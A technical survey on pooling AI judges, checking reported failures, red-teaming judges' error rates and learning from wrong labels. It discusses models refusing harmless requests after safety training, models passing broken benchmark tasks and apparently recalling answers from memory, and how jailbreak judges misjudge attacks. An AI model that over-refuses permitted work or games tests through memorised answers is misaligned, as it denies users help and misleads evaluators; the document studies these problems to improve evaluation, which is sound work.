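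*Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) defends its panel of GPT-5.4 Thinking, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 by showing that each judge often casts the deciding vote. For example, Gemini and Claude disagreed on 22.1% of judgments, which left GPT-5.4 to decide. This shows that the judges aren't redundant, but a judge that voted at random would break just as many ties. Justifying the third judge would require checking whether its deciding votes are right.

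### Where Dawid-Skene beats majority vote

Modeling each rater's errors usually helps when the raters are human. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (2024) analyzes ratings by dentists and by crowdworkers, and reports that such rating models outperform majority voting. Results are mixed for panels of language models. The table combines Kohli's tests with those in *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026), which used 11 to 20 small models as judges.

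| Dataset | Source | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | Kohli | 72.0% | 70.7% | – |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | Kohli | 77.7% | 77.6% | – |
| AlphaNLI (choosing an explanation) | Kohli | 88.7% | 89.5% | – |
| RewardBench (better response) | Kohli | 92.7% | 92.7% | – |
| Chatbot Arena (preferred response) | Zhao and colleagues | 51.7% | 54.6% | 56.4% |
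| CivilComments (toxicity) | Zhao and colleagues | 69.1% | 73.5% | 74.9% |
| PKU-BETTER (better response) | Zhao and colleagues | 70.1% | 55.1% | 77.9% |
| PKU-SAFER (safer response) | Zhao and colleagues | 69.8% | 54.8% | 73.1% |
| SHP (preferred response) | Zhao and colleagues | 62.6% | 61.2% | 69.5% |
| Summarize (preferred summary) | Zhao and colleagues | 60.0% | 70.5% | 81.4% |

Dawid-Skene can improve results by ten points or worsen them by fifteen. It infers the hidden label that best explains the judges' agreement, so if the judges share a preference for some feature, that label may partly track the feature instead of quality. This could explain the large losses on the two PKU datasets, though Zhao and colleagues don't test it. The hidden factor they found in PKU-SAFER correlated only weakly with length (0.12), so length alone is an unlikely cause.

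Zhao and colleagues' method, CARE, models such common causes explicitly. It splits the inverse of the covariance matrix of the judges' scores into a sparse part, which captures direct links between particular judges, and a low-rank part, which captures a few hidden causes that each affect many judges. One of these causes should be quality, and the others might be length or style. One version, CARE-SVD, weights each judge by how strongly its scores respond to quality. The other, CARE-Tensor, sorts the judges into three groups whose scores are independent of one another once quality and one other cause are known. It then separates the four combinations of high or low quality with that cause present or absent.

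CARE still has to identify which hidden cause is quality. By default it picks the one responsible for the most shared variation, which is a mistake if the judges agree more about length than about quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated items when that is a risk, so CARE, too, may need gold items for information the votes can't provide.

CARE-Tensor beat majority vote on all six of the classification and preference datasets, while CARE-SVD did worse than majority vote on three. The paper's largest improvement is a 26.8% cut in error relative to majority vote on a scoring dataset, but the cut is about 9% relative to a plain average of the scores. On deliberately empty answers consisting only of "Thought process:", majority vote marked 67% as correct and CARE-Tensor marked none. The reduction was smaller for answers that only promised to reason step by step, where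 the share wrongly marked correct fell from 57% with majority vote to 39% with CARE-Tensor.

Kohli argues that no aggregation method can overcome correlated votes, and reports that Dawid-Skene and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of the gap to what independent votes would achieve. CARE's gains suggest that this claim is too general. Kohli didn't test CARE, and Zhao and colleagues gave it graded scores from more judges, which contain more information about common causes than nine bare labels. The judges in that study were also much weaker, so it isn't clear that CARE would do as well with the strongest models.

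### Small evaluation sets

Estimating confusion matrices takes a lot of data. On a five-point scale, each rater's matrix has 25 cells, so five raters have 125. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, found that with 50 items, 86% of these cells contained fewer than five observations. Ahn's alternative, AGORA, gives each rater one sensitivity α and four ordered thresholds β, so five raters need only 25 parameters. If an item's hidden quality is q, the probability that a rater scores it at level m or higher is σ(αq − β_m), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A rater whose scores barely change with quality has a low α and therefore little influence on the pooled judgment.

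Ahn compared the pooled scores with human ratings of 1,600 news summaries. The rank correlation was 0.521 for a plain average, 0.555 for Dawid-Skene and 0.556 for AGORA. On random subsets of 50 summaries, the plain average scored 0.526, Dawid-Skene 0.529 and AGORA 0.550. Dropping the highest and lowest score before averaging gave 0.545, which is most of AGORA's gain over the plain average, without fitting a model. On 50-item subsets of a dialogue dataset, however, dropping those scores barely improved on the plain average (0.672 against 0.668), while AGORA reached 0.696. CARE scored below Dawid-Skene on all three of Ahn's full datasets, but it had only five judges from which to infer common causes.

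Weighting the judges is useful when some are much better than others. Ahn estimates how much they differ without human labels, by computing each judge's average rank correlation with the other judges and dividing the standard deviation of these averages by their mean. Across 60 random panels, AGORA's advantage over the plain average tended to rise with this ratio (rank correlations of 0.73 on the summaries and 0.61 on the dialogues). A low ratio doesn't show that the panel is accurate, because judges who all make the same mistakes also have similar average correlations with one another.

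### Another rater, a better rater or a clearer question

Adding another rater is worthwhile when errors are scattered and the label of a particular item matters, as in a test set. For training data, it is often cheaper to label more items once each. At 75.5% accuracy, random noise multiplies the number of examples in the earlier bound by 3.8. Taking the majority of three raters lowers the factor to 2.05, but each example then needs three labels, which comes to 6.1 labels for every clean example the learner would have needed. Labeling each item once is better as long as new items are cheap and the errors are random.

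For labeling a single item correctly, one rater who is right 90% of the time is worth five who are right 75.5% of the time. For training on plentiful items, that rater is worth about two and a half of them. These ratios allow a buyer to compare prices. Buying a better rater is also safer when the existing ones share errors. On three of Kohli's four datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by between 2.5 and 6.5 points, although finding that judge requires verified labels. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test of how well judges predict people's preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, compared a small model trained on human preferences with the majority vote of eight untrained judges. The options were either of two responses or a tie. The majority matched the human label only about half the time, and the trained model did significantly better in both test conditions.

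An evaluator with access to only a few expert judgments could use them on the items where the panel is most likely to be wrong. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) ranks items by combining three signs of likely error: the panel is undecided, a judge's confidence doesn't match what the other judges' answers predict, or verdicts change when the responses are reordered or the instructions are changed. On Chatbot Arena, the majority of 17 judges was wrong on 34% of all items and on 19.5% of the half that the method ranked safest. That is a useful reduction, but an evaluator who sent only the other half to experts would still accept wrong verdicts on nearly a fifth of the rest.

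If raters disagree because the question is unclear, or agree because they all misread it, the question needs to change. One simple improvement is to let raters declare a tie. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove in *BayesJudge* that forced choices can't reveal how often two responses are equally good. For example, response A gets 60% of the votes if every rater has a preference and 60% prefer A, but also if 80% see no difference and split evenly while the other 20% all prefer A.

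Showing the responses in both orders separates a judge's preference from a habit of choosing whichever comes first. In Zhang and colleagues' model, the log-odds of choosing A are 2θ + 2β when A comes first and 2θ − 2β when it comes second, where θ is the preference and β the position bias. Averaging the two log-odds cancels the bias, whereas collecting more votes in a single order makes the estimate more precise but leaves the bias in. For example, a judge who picks A 80% of the time when it comes first and 40% when it comes second would pick it about 62% of the time without the bias.

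### When pooling erases a minority view

All of these methods assume that each item has one true label. Suppose instead that 35% of the intended users find a joke offensive and the rest don't. A majority of five randomly chosen raters will call it offensive about 24% of the time, and a majority of 51 only about 1% of the time. A larger panel more reliably gives the majority's view, which is the right label if the target is what most users think, but the wrong one if the target is whether a joke will offend a substantial number of people.

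If the same people dissent repeatedly, Dawid-Skene estimates that they are inaccurate and gives their votes less weight on every item, including those where they know more than the others. Dissent is more likely to reflect a real view if people repeat it when asked again and if it is concentrated on particular subjects. Zhang and colleagues' method found different answering patterns among experts and crowdworkers without information about which raters belonged to which group. However, it gives each rater a single confusion matrix for all items, so it could miss a group that differs from the majority on only one subject.

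Keeping the vote counts preserves some of the information that a single label discards, but five votes give only a rough estimate of a minority's size. Estimating a 35% share to within ten percentage points takes about 90 raters. Few projects can afford that many for every item, so they would have to choose in advance the subjects on which a minority's answer matters and recruit enough raters from that minority to measure its answer.

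## Checking whether a reported failure is real

Pooling judges makes false alarms rarer but doesn't eliminate them, so a team still needs to check whether a reported failure is real before changing a system because of it. How reliable that check is depends on what the team can compare the report against. Engineers who verify hardware and software can sometimes get a definite answer by replaying the failure on the system itself, while teams that correct language models usually have only another fallible judgment.

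### Abstraction refinement

Model checking proves that a program always has a required property by exploring every state the program can reach. Large programs have too many states for this, so engineers merge similar states and check the smaller, abstract program instead. Merging creates behavior that the real program lacks, so the checker can report failures that could never happen. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) calls these false reports spurious counterexamples and uses them to improve the abstraction.

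One of their examples is a traffic light that cycles from red to green to yellow and back to red. The property to prove is that the light always turns red again. Suppose the abstraction merges green and yellow into a group called "go". One group leads to another if any state in the first leads to any state in the second. Green leads to yellow, so "go" leads to itself, and the checker reports a failure in which the light leaves red and stays in "go" forever.

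Next, the method replays this failure on the real light, following its transitions for as long as they match the reported groups. Red leads to green and green leads to yellow, but yellow leads only to red. The real light must therefore leave "go" after two steps and can't stay there forever, so the counterexample is spurious. The method then splits "go" into green and yellow and checks again, and the property now holds.

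That split only restored the original program, but in larger programs most groups can stay merged. A second example has 12 states in four groups of three, and the reported failure passes through the groups in order. The replay tracks every state the program could be in at each step: first 1, 2 and 3, then 4, 5 and 6, then only 9, and then none, because 9 has no transition into the last group. The abstract program allowed the last step only because state 7, which is in the same group as 9, has such a transition, but the program never reaches 7. Separating 9 from 7 removes the false path. State 8 isn't reachable and doesn't lead to the last group, so it could go with either. Finding the split that adds the fewest groups is NP-hard in general, so Clarke and colleagues put states like 8 with states like 7, which may create more groups than necessary.

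This refinement process always ends for a finite program if every failure of the property takes the form of a path or a loop. Each spurious counterexample splits a group, and a program with n states can't have more than n groups, so there can be at most n − 1 splits before the checker finds either a real failure or a proof. The proof is valid for the real program because merging states only adds behavior, so a property that holds on every run of the abstract program also holds on every run of the real one. The added behavior can cause false alarms, but the replay catches all of them because it is exact. On a Fujitsu processor design with about 500 latches, which two other model checkers couldn't handle, the method found a previously unknown bug after three rounds of refinement.

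A false counterexample can permanently remove the target from Halving's list. Here it changes only the abstraction, and always improves it by adding a distinction that exists in the program.

Language models can also learn from an exact teacher. In *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents*, Liu, Sala and colleagues (2026) had models infer regular expressions, which are patterns that describe sets of strings. Every counterexample the models worked from was true, because software can compare two regular expressions exactly and return strings on which they differ. On the hardest tasks, success rose from 3.2% with ordinary prompting to 38.1% in one collection, and from 38.9% to 74.1% in another. Some of the gain may come from extra steps in which the model reflected on its errors and repaired its answer.

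### Tests that reject correct code

Anyone can rerun a software test and get the same result, as with an exact replay. But the test compares the program's behavior with what the test's author expected, and a correct program can behave differently.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from real bug reports in open-source projects. A model receives the report and the code, writes a fix, and succeeds if the fix passes tests that the model can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every issue they raised. They found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of the audited problems. In 35.5% the tests demanded particular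 implementation details, in 18.8% they checked for functions that the description didn't mention, and 5.1% had other faults.

In one problem from the pylint project, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the description, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In a problem from sympy, a mathematics library, the original developers fixed three bugs at once, and the tests cover all three even though the description covers only one.

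OpenAI chose problems that models often failed, where faulty tests would be most common, so the audited problems were not a random sample. The flawed ones make up about 16% of the full set, and the true share could be higher because the audit didn't cover the other 362 problems. But the audited group is the relevant one for someone investigating why a strong model fails, and in more than half of that group, the failures were at least partly due to flaws in the problem.

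OpenAI recommended the benchmark SWE-bench Pro in its place, then withdrew that recommendation about five months later in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026). An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents reviewed the flagged tasks, and a researcher, who made the final decision, judged 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Human engineers, five to a task, reviewed the same flagged tasks and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Neither review would have found broken tasks that the filter missed.

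Some of the faults let wrong code pass. Human reviewers named tests that cover too little of the requested feature as the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents. The scores also suggest that models pass some broken tasks. The best pass rate had reached 80.3%. If 30% of tasks are broken, even a model that solved every sound task would have to pass broken ones amounting to about 10% of the benchmark to reach that score. Incomplete tests could explain this, and so could memory. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them included a parameter name that it recalled from the software's release notes.

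A faulty test does more harm when a model uses it to revise its code. *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (2025) compared program repair using the benchmark's tests with repair using tests the models wrote themselves. Pass rates improved significantly over successive rounds with the benchmark's tests, but the models struggled even on basic problems when they used their own. Some of the self-written tests specified the wrong output, so a model could break a correct program while trying to pass them. These tests might also have missed real bugs, so false alarms may not explain the whole difference.

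### How red-teaming judges decide

In red-teaming, testers try to make a model produce harmful content, and an automated judge labels each attempt as successful or unsuccessful. A successful attempt is a failure of the model and counts as a positive, so the false-positive rate is the share of unsuccessful attempts that the judge labels successful.

Early studies counted an attempt as successful if the response didn't begin with a standard refusal phrase. Others used classifiers that detect toxic language. Both methods can give wrong results because they depend on a response's wording rather than its substance. A response can avoid the standard phrases without giving any useful help. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a scorer that reported many successes against one system, most of which were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase from the request.

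*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six newer judges with human labels on two datasets. JailbreakQR has 400 responses, including refusals. JailMeter-Eva has 330 and leaves out explicit refusals, so it contains more borderline cases. Five of the judges ran on the same language model, and the sixth, HarmBench, used its own classifier.

| Judge | How it decides that an attempt succeeded | Agreement with human labels |
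|---|---|---|
| JADES | Splits the request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each | Best on both: 92.3% and 95.2% |
| StrongReject | Gives refusals zero, then rates how specific and convincing other responses are | Second on both: 89.5% and 93.0% |
| HarmBench | Uses a classifier trained to recognize a described harmful behavior | 88.3% on JailbreakQR |
| JailMeter | Extracts the relevant parts of the response, then judges only those | Below JADES and StrongReject on both |
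| JailbreakRadar | Requires new content, some help or willingness to help, and relevance | Well below the top three on both |
| JailbreakBench | Asks for a single overall verdict | 85.5% on JailMeter-Eva |

The JailbreakBench result shows why overall agreement can mislead. Humans labeled 73 of the 330 JailMeter-Eva responses as successful. Mu's figures imply that JailbreakBench flagged 85 responses, including 55 of those 73, and that the other 30 were false alarms. It agreed with the human labels on 85.5% of responses, but more than a third of the successes it reported were wrong. JADES had the lowest false-positive rate on both datasets, at 5.8% and 3.9%.

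Each dataset came from a project that also built one of the judges, which could give that judge an advantage. JADES did best on JailMeter's dataset as well as its own, so that advantage can't fully explain its lead.

A judge that does well on one collection of responses may do badly on another. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges on 6,442 human-verified samples and found that, on average, they did only slightly better than chance. The paper attributes this to differences between the responses produced in red-teaming and those the judges were trained to recognize. For example, an attack can distort the model's output until it no longer resembles an ordinary harmful response. The attack's reported success rate may then be higher only because it triggers more false positives.

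### An audit of 600 attempts

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) checked the judge that the research organization FAR.AI uses to compare companies' models. The judge counts an attempt as successful only if the response complies with the request, stays relevant to it, and contains enough of the harmful content on a checklist. Five members of the organization's red team labeled 600 responses. Two people labeled each response in a fifth of the sample, and the kappa between them was 0.80.

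The judge flagged 8 of 354 unsuccessful attempts, a false-positive rate of 2.3%, and missed 58 of 246 successful ones, a false-negative rate of 23.6%. The judge flags a response only if it meets three conditions at once, which probably contributes to this pattern.

These figures include a correction to the human labels. The judge and the first set of labels disagreed on 84 responses, so reviewers relabeled those responses without seeing either verdict. They overturned 18 of the 84 human labels. Before the correction, the two error rates were 2.9% and 28.5%. Nobody relabeled the other 516 responses, so any errors shared by the judge and the first labels remain.

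Other judges mostly make the opposite error and flag safe responses as unsafe. In *SARSteer* (2025), a judge checking responses from models that process audio flagged 43 of 314 safe responses (13.7%) and missed 3 of 186 unsafe ones (1.6%). The judge flagged the 43 because of their topic, although all were clear refusals that went on to explain the danger or suggest a legitimate alternative.

### Rarer failures make flags less reliable

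A false-positive rate of 2.3% sounds low, and in the FAR.AI audit 188 of the 196 flagged responses (96%) were real failures. But 41% of the responses in that sample were successful attacks. If π is the share of responses that are real failures, t the judge's true-positive rate and f its false-positive rate, Bayes' rule gives the formula in *Agentic Security*:

$$\text{share of flags that are real}=\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f}.$$

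Here t is 76.4%, because the judge misses 23.6% of failures, and f is 2.3%. The table applies these rates to 100,000 responses.

| Share of responses that fail | Real failures flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are real | Real failures missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7,640 | 2,070 | 79% | 2,360 |
| 1% | 764 | 2,277 | 25% | 236 |
| 0.1% | 76 | 2,298 | 3% | 24 |

As the model improves, the number of real failures falls while the number of false alarms hardly changes. Once fewer than about 2.9% of responses fail, most flags are false. The share of responses flagged also stops reflecting progress. Cutting the true failure rate from 1% to 0.1% lowers that share only from 3.0% to 2.4%, so estimating the remaining failure rate requires correcting for the judge's errors.

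The 95% interval for the false-positive rate runs from 1.1% to 4.4%, so at a 1% failure rate, between 15% and 41% of flags would be real. FAR.AI also chose roughly equal numbers of flagged and unflagged responses for the 400 it took from the two weaker models. If the judge flags fewer than half of these models' responses in ordinary use, the audit overstates the judge's false-positive rate and understates its false-negative rate.

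The other 200 responses were a random sample from two more robust models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The judge flagged two of them, both wrongly, which is a false-positive rate of 1%. If 0.1% of responses failed, only 7% of flags would be real at that rate. A lower false-positive rate delays the problem, but if the failure rate keeps falling and the false-positive rate doesn't fall with it, false alarms eventually outnumber real failures.

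A team that patches its model after every flag would therefore waste about 20% of its patches when the failure rate is 10%, and about 97% when it is 0.1%. The wasted share grows as the system improves, even though the judge is no worse than before. The team may not notice, because it keeps getting flags at nearly the same rate.

### Reproduce, judge again, then ask a person

The easiest check is to reproduce the failure, which for code means rerunning the failed test in a clean environment. This catches failures caused by the wrong operating system or Python version, which OpenAI found in the original SWE-bench, but not persistent errors such as a test that rejects correct code.

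The team should judge the same response again to check whether the judge is consistent, and send the same prompt again to see how often the model fails, since its responses can vary. A failure that doesn't recur may still be real, because a model that fails on 5% of tries with a prompt will pass a single repeat 95% of the time. The team should therefore keep the original response for the later checks and use the repeats to decide how urgent the problem is.

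The next step is to send the flagged responses to a second judge. This also takes little extra work, since at a 0.1% failure rate it adds only 2,374 judgments to the original 100,000. Suppose the second judge has the same error rates and errs independently. It would confirm about 58 of the 76 real failures and only 53 of the 2,298 false alarms, so about half of the remaining flags would be real. If it instead repeated half of the first judge's false alarms, about 1,150 would remain and only 5% of flags would be real. This could happen if, for example, both judges flagged the same careful refusals because of their topic. In either case, the second judge would discard about a quarter of the real failures the first one found.

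A second checker's ability may matter more than its independence. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) studied repairs that language models made to code after a software interface changed. Tests that the small model Qwen3-8B wrote for its own repairs let through 24.0% of the wrong ones, compared with 7.0% for tests from a separate writer. Yet across several model families, a model's tests let through 16.1% of its own wrong repairs and 18.7% of other models', so models were apparently no worse at catching their own mistakes than each other's. The study measured missed failures, and this result might not carry over to false alarms.

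Human review comes last because it takes the most time. At five minutes per response, reviewing all 2,374 flags would take about 198 hours, and reviewers would read 31 responses for every real failure. If a second judge with independent errors checked the flags first, 111 would remain, and reviewing them would take about nine hours. If the second judge repeated half of the first judge's false alarms, the review would take about 100 hours.

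One reviewer isn't always enough, as the 18 overturned labels in the FAR.AI audit show. Three experts had approved every problem in SWE-bench Verified, yet OpenAI's audit later found many flaws. Reviewers should work without knowing the judge's verdict, and the batch should include some unflagged responses, because checking only flagged ones can't reveal missed failures. The judge had passed 206 of the FAR.AI responses from the two weaker models, and 58 of those were real failures.

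When a flag is false, the judge or the test needs repair, just as a spurious counterexample leads to a change in the abstraction and not in the program. The 43 false alarms in *SARSteer* all followed one pattern, so instructing the judge about refusals that discuss the topic might prevent many such alarms. Unlike a split in abstraction refinement, such a change can introduce new errors, and the process is not guaranteed to end. The team has to measure the revised judge on newly labeled responses.

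### Over-refusal

A false alarm can lead a team to train a model away from a response that was already acceptable. If the request was harmless, the model learns to refuse something it should answer. If the request was harmful and the model refused and explained why, it may learn to stop explaining its refusals.

Safety training can make models refuse harmless requests, a known side effect called over-refusal. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) describes two tests for it, XSTest and OR-Bench, which use requests that sound risky but are harmless in context. The paper cites evidence that models often overgeneralize from particular words or meanings.

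*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) measured this effect while training three small models on harmful requests paired with refusals. Two of them learned to resist more than 90% of harmful requests, and the third more than 75%. But the models also refused over 20% of harmless requests that looked harmful. In the smallest model, the probability of refusing an ordinary request reached about 10% during the early and middle stages of training, although the researchers tracked only one representative request of each type. They explain that training on one request also changes the model's responses to requests it represents similarly, so refusals can spread from harmful requests to harmless ones.

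The training examples in that experiment were meant to be correct, and *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that models trained with correct safety labels may still reject harmless requests. False alarms therefore can't be the only cause of over-refusal, and neither paper isolates their effect. Still, if true corrections can make a model refuse harmless requests, false ones probably do more damage, because they can directly teach it to refuse a harmless request, and the refusal can spread to similar ones. At a 1% failure rate, three out of four unchecked patches would be based on a false alarm.

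A team can watch for this by testing harmless but risky-sounding requests after every patch, which requires a judge that recognizes refusals. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that its safety judge correctly classified 98.3% of 120 responses as refusals or compliance. When the researchers used the same judge to measure false refusals, its agreement with human labels (kappa) was only 0.48, because it counted vague alternatives as answers. A new prompt with stricter criteria raised kappa to 0.81, compared with 0.60 for WildGuard, a classifier widely used for this purpose.

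## Choosing an online learner that survives a known number of wrong labels

Checks don't catch every wrong label, so an online learner has to tolerate some. If at most k labels in the whole sequence are wrong, several learners can guarantee a finite number of mistakes, but some of their mistake bounds are three times as large as others. The comparison here uses a class of N = 1,024 rules that includes the target, and an adversary that can place k = 10 wrong labels anywhere in the sequence. If every label were correct, Halving would make at most ten mistakes.

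In these guarantees, a mistake is an answer that differs from the teacher's label, even if the label is wrong. The learner can't count its true mistakes because it never finds out which labels were wrong.

### Restarting Halving

Halving fails because a false label can strike the target off its list. The simplest repair is to restore the whole list whenever no rule is left. Ten mistakes leave at most one of the 1,024 rules, and an eleventh empties the list. The list can empty only if the target has disagreed with a label, so every restart uses up at least one of the ten wrong labels. The learner therefore restarts at most ten times, after at most 11 mistakes each time, and makes at most ten more mistakes after the last restart:

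$$k(\log_2 N+1)+\log_2 N = 10\times 11+10 = 120.$$

If the inputs include every possible pattern of answers from the rules, an adversary can force all 120 mistakes. It gives ten true labels that each halve the list, until only the target remains. It then gives a false label that contradicts the target, which erases the learner's progress from those ten labels, and starts again.

### Weighted Majority

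Littlestone and Warmuth's Weighted Majority algorithm starts every rule with weight 1 and never discards a rule. The learner predicts the label whose rules have the greater total weight. It then reduces the weight of every rule that disagreed with the teacher, by half in the simplest version.

When the learner makes a mistake, at least half of the total weight was behind the wrong answer. Halving that part removes at least a quarter of the total, so after M mistakes the total is at most N(3/4)^M. The target has disagreed with at most k labels, so its own weight is still at least 2^(−k). A single rule can't weigh more than all the rules together, so

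$$2^{-k}\le N\left(\tfrac34\right)^M,\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad M\le\frac{k+\log_2 N}{\log_2(4/3)}\approx 2.41\,(k+\log_2 N).$$

For the example, this gives 48 mistakes. The proof has the same structure as the one for Halving, but it uses the claim that the target's weight never falls below 2^(−k) instead of the claim that the target never leaves the list.

The learner can also multiply weights by some other factor β below 1. The bound, which Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues (1996), in *On-line Prediction and Conversion Strategies*, quote from Littlestone and Warmuth, then becomes

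$$M\le\frac{\log_2 N+k\log_2(1/\beta)}{\log_2\frac{2}{1+\beta}}.$$

A factor near 1 makes the learner slow to reduce the influence of bad rules, while a factor near 0 makes it almost discard a rule after one mistake, as Halving does. In the example, the best factor is about 0.29, which lowers the bound to 44.

### Binomial Weights

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues improve on this with Binomial Weights, an algorithm that makes fuller use of the value of k. In effect, it replaces each rule with many variants, each of which reverses the rule's answers in a different set of at most k rounds. One variant of the target reverses the target's answers in exactly the rounds with false labels, so it always agrees with the teacher. The learner can therefore run Halving on the variants without eliminating that one.

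If the learner revises its list only after mistakes, only those rounds matter, and the length of the sequence drops out of the calculation. Over q mistakes, each rule has one variant for every way of placing up to k errors in q rounds. Each mistake removes at least half of the variants, and at least one survives, so q mistakes are possible only if

$$2^q\le N\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{q}{i}.$$

With N = 1,024 and k = 10, the right-hand side is about 1.25 trillion at q = 40, while 2^40 is about 1.10 trillion, so the condition holds. At q = 41 the right-hand side is about 1.63 trillion and 2^41 is about 2.20 trillion, so it fails. The learner therefore makes at most 40 mistakes.

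The algorithm can calculate how many of a rule's variants would give each answer, so it doesn't have to list billions of them. At the start of the example, about 1.22 billion variants of each rule give the rule's own answer in the next mistake round, and 374 million give the opposite. A rule's weight is the number of its variants that remain. After the first mistake, a rule that agreed with the label keeps about 77% of its weight, and one that disagreed keeps about 23%. The second rule therefore has 0.31 times the weight of the first, close to the best fixed factor for Weighted Majority. But these shares change during the run. After 20 mistakes, a rule that disagreed with the label at the next mistake would keep about 41% of its weight if it had used none of its ten errors, and nothing if it had used all ten.

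Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove that this bound is never worse than the Weighted Majority bound, whatever factor β Weighted Majority uses. They also limit how much any other deterministic learner could improve on it. Their formula implies that for some set of 1,024 rules, every sequence of 32 labels differs from some rule's answers in at most ten places. An adversary can therefore reject the learner's answer 32 times in a row while giving at most ten wrong labels. For very large classes, Binomial Weights is within one mistake of the best possible, but the proof requires N to be on the order of 2^(2^k), which is far more than 1,024 when k is 10.

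### Ulam's game of questions with lies

The same count appears in a game that the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam introduced. Carol thinks of a number from 1 to N, and Paul tries to find it by asking yes-or-no questions. Carol may lie up to k times. The problem is to determine how many questions Paul needs.

Once Paul has fixed how he will choose his questions, Carol's number and the positions of her lies determine her answers. If two different numbers could produce the same sequence of answers, Paul couldn't tell them apart. He therefore needs a separate sequence for every combination of a number and a set of lies, and q questions provide only 2^q sequences. So q has to satisfy

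$$N\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{q}{i}\le 2^q.$$

With 1,024 numbers and ten lies, Paul needs at least 41 questions, one more than the most mistakes Binomial Weights can make. With two numbers and one lie, he needs three questions. He can ask "Is it the first?" three times and believe the majority.

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues describe both problems with chips moving through a row of k + 1 bins. In Ulam's game each chip is a number, and it moves one bin along whenever Carol's answer contradicts it. A chip that would move past the last bin drops out, because Carol would have lied more than k times if that were her number. In the prediction problem each chip is a rule, and it moves when the rule disagrees with a label. The adversary takes Paul's place and chooses an input, which divides the rules into two groups by their answers. The learner takes Carol's place and decides which group moves.

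The players' goals are reversed, though. Carol wants to prolong the game, and the learner wants to shorten it because every round is a mistake. Yet when N is large enough, Paul's best strategy is the same in both games. He divides the chips so evenly by weight that the game lasts equally long whichever way Carol answers.

### The exact bound for any class

All of these bounds depend on the number of rules, so they can overstate how hard a class is to learn. Filmus and colleagues found the exact bound by extending the Littlestone dimension to false labels. A tree of inputs is k-shattered if, for every path from the root to a leaf, some rule disagrees with at most k of the labels on the path. The k-Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest complete tree that the class k-shatters, and it equals the smallest number of mistakes a deterministic learner can guarantee. With k = 0, this is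 the ordinary Littlestone dimension d.

The optimal learner gives each rule a budget of k disagreements. Each time a rule disagrees with a label, the learner subtracts one from the rule's budget, or removes the rule if its budget is already zero. At each input, the learner considers the two lists of rules and remaining budgets that would result from a label of 0 or 1, and predicts the label whose list would have the greater dimension. Every mistake lowers the dimension by at least one, for the same reason as in Littlestone's standard optimal algorithm.

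In the earlier example with eight threshold rules, a truthful teacher could force three mistakes, and one false label could make Halving err without limit. The optimal learner for k = 1 makes at most five mistakes. The counting formula gives this bound, since 2^5 = 32 is less than 8 × 6 = 48, while 2^6 = 64 exceeds 8 × 7 = 56. An adversary can force all five. It follows the shattered tree for two mistakes, which leaves two rules that disagree on the next input. It then presents that input three times and rejects every answer. One of the two rules disagrees with at most one of the labels given, so the adversary has stayed within its allowance of one false label.

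The same strategy forces at least 2k + d mistakes for any class with at least two rules. Filmus and colleagues show that the optimum isn't much higher:

$$2k+\Theta(d)+O(\sqrt{kd}).$$

Here Θ(d) means a quantity between two fixed multiples of d, and O(√(kd)) means at most a fixed multiple of √(kd). When k is much larger than d, each wrong label adds about two mistakes. The formula also covers infinite classes with a finite dimension, for which Binomial Weights gives no bound.

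Computing these dimensions can be very hard, so someone who already has a working learner may prefer to make it tolerate errors. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues do this by running many copies of the learner and combining their predictions. When the combined prediction disagrees with the teacher, each copy that also disagreed splits in two. One new copy ignores the label as false, and the other accepts it and learns from it. Both get less weight than the copy they replace. If the original learner makes at most M mistakes on true labels, the combination makes at most about 4.4(k + M) mistakes. The method requires no knowledge of the original learner's rules, but it can need a lot of computation. For k = 10 and M = 10, the bound is 88 mistakes, more than twice the bound for Binomial Weights, and the number of copies may grow roughly as the tenth power of the number of mistakes.

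### Why a wrong label costs two mistakes, or one

Suppose two rules give different answers on input x, and up to ten labels may be false. An adversary presents x to a deterministic learner 21 times and always gives the label opposite to the learner's answer. One of the two labels comes up at most ten times, so the rule that gives the other label on x disagrees with at most ten labels and could be the target. If it is, the learner has made 21 mistakes with at most ten false labels.

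This works because the adversary can calculate a deterministic learner's next answer. If the learner tosses a coin that the adversary can't see, then repeating x costs it only half a mistake per round on average. Filmus and colleagues give the exact optimum for two rules, where the expected number of mistakes is

$$k+\frac{(k+\frac12)\binom{2k}{k}}{4^k}.$$

With ten wrong labels, that is 11.85 instead of 21.

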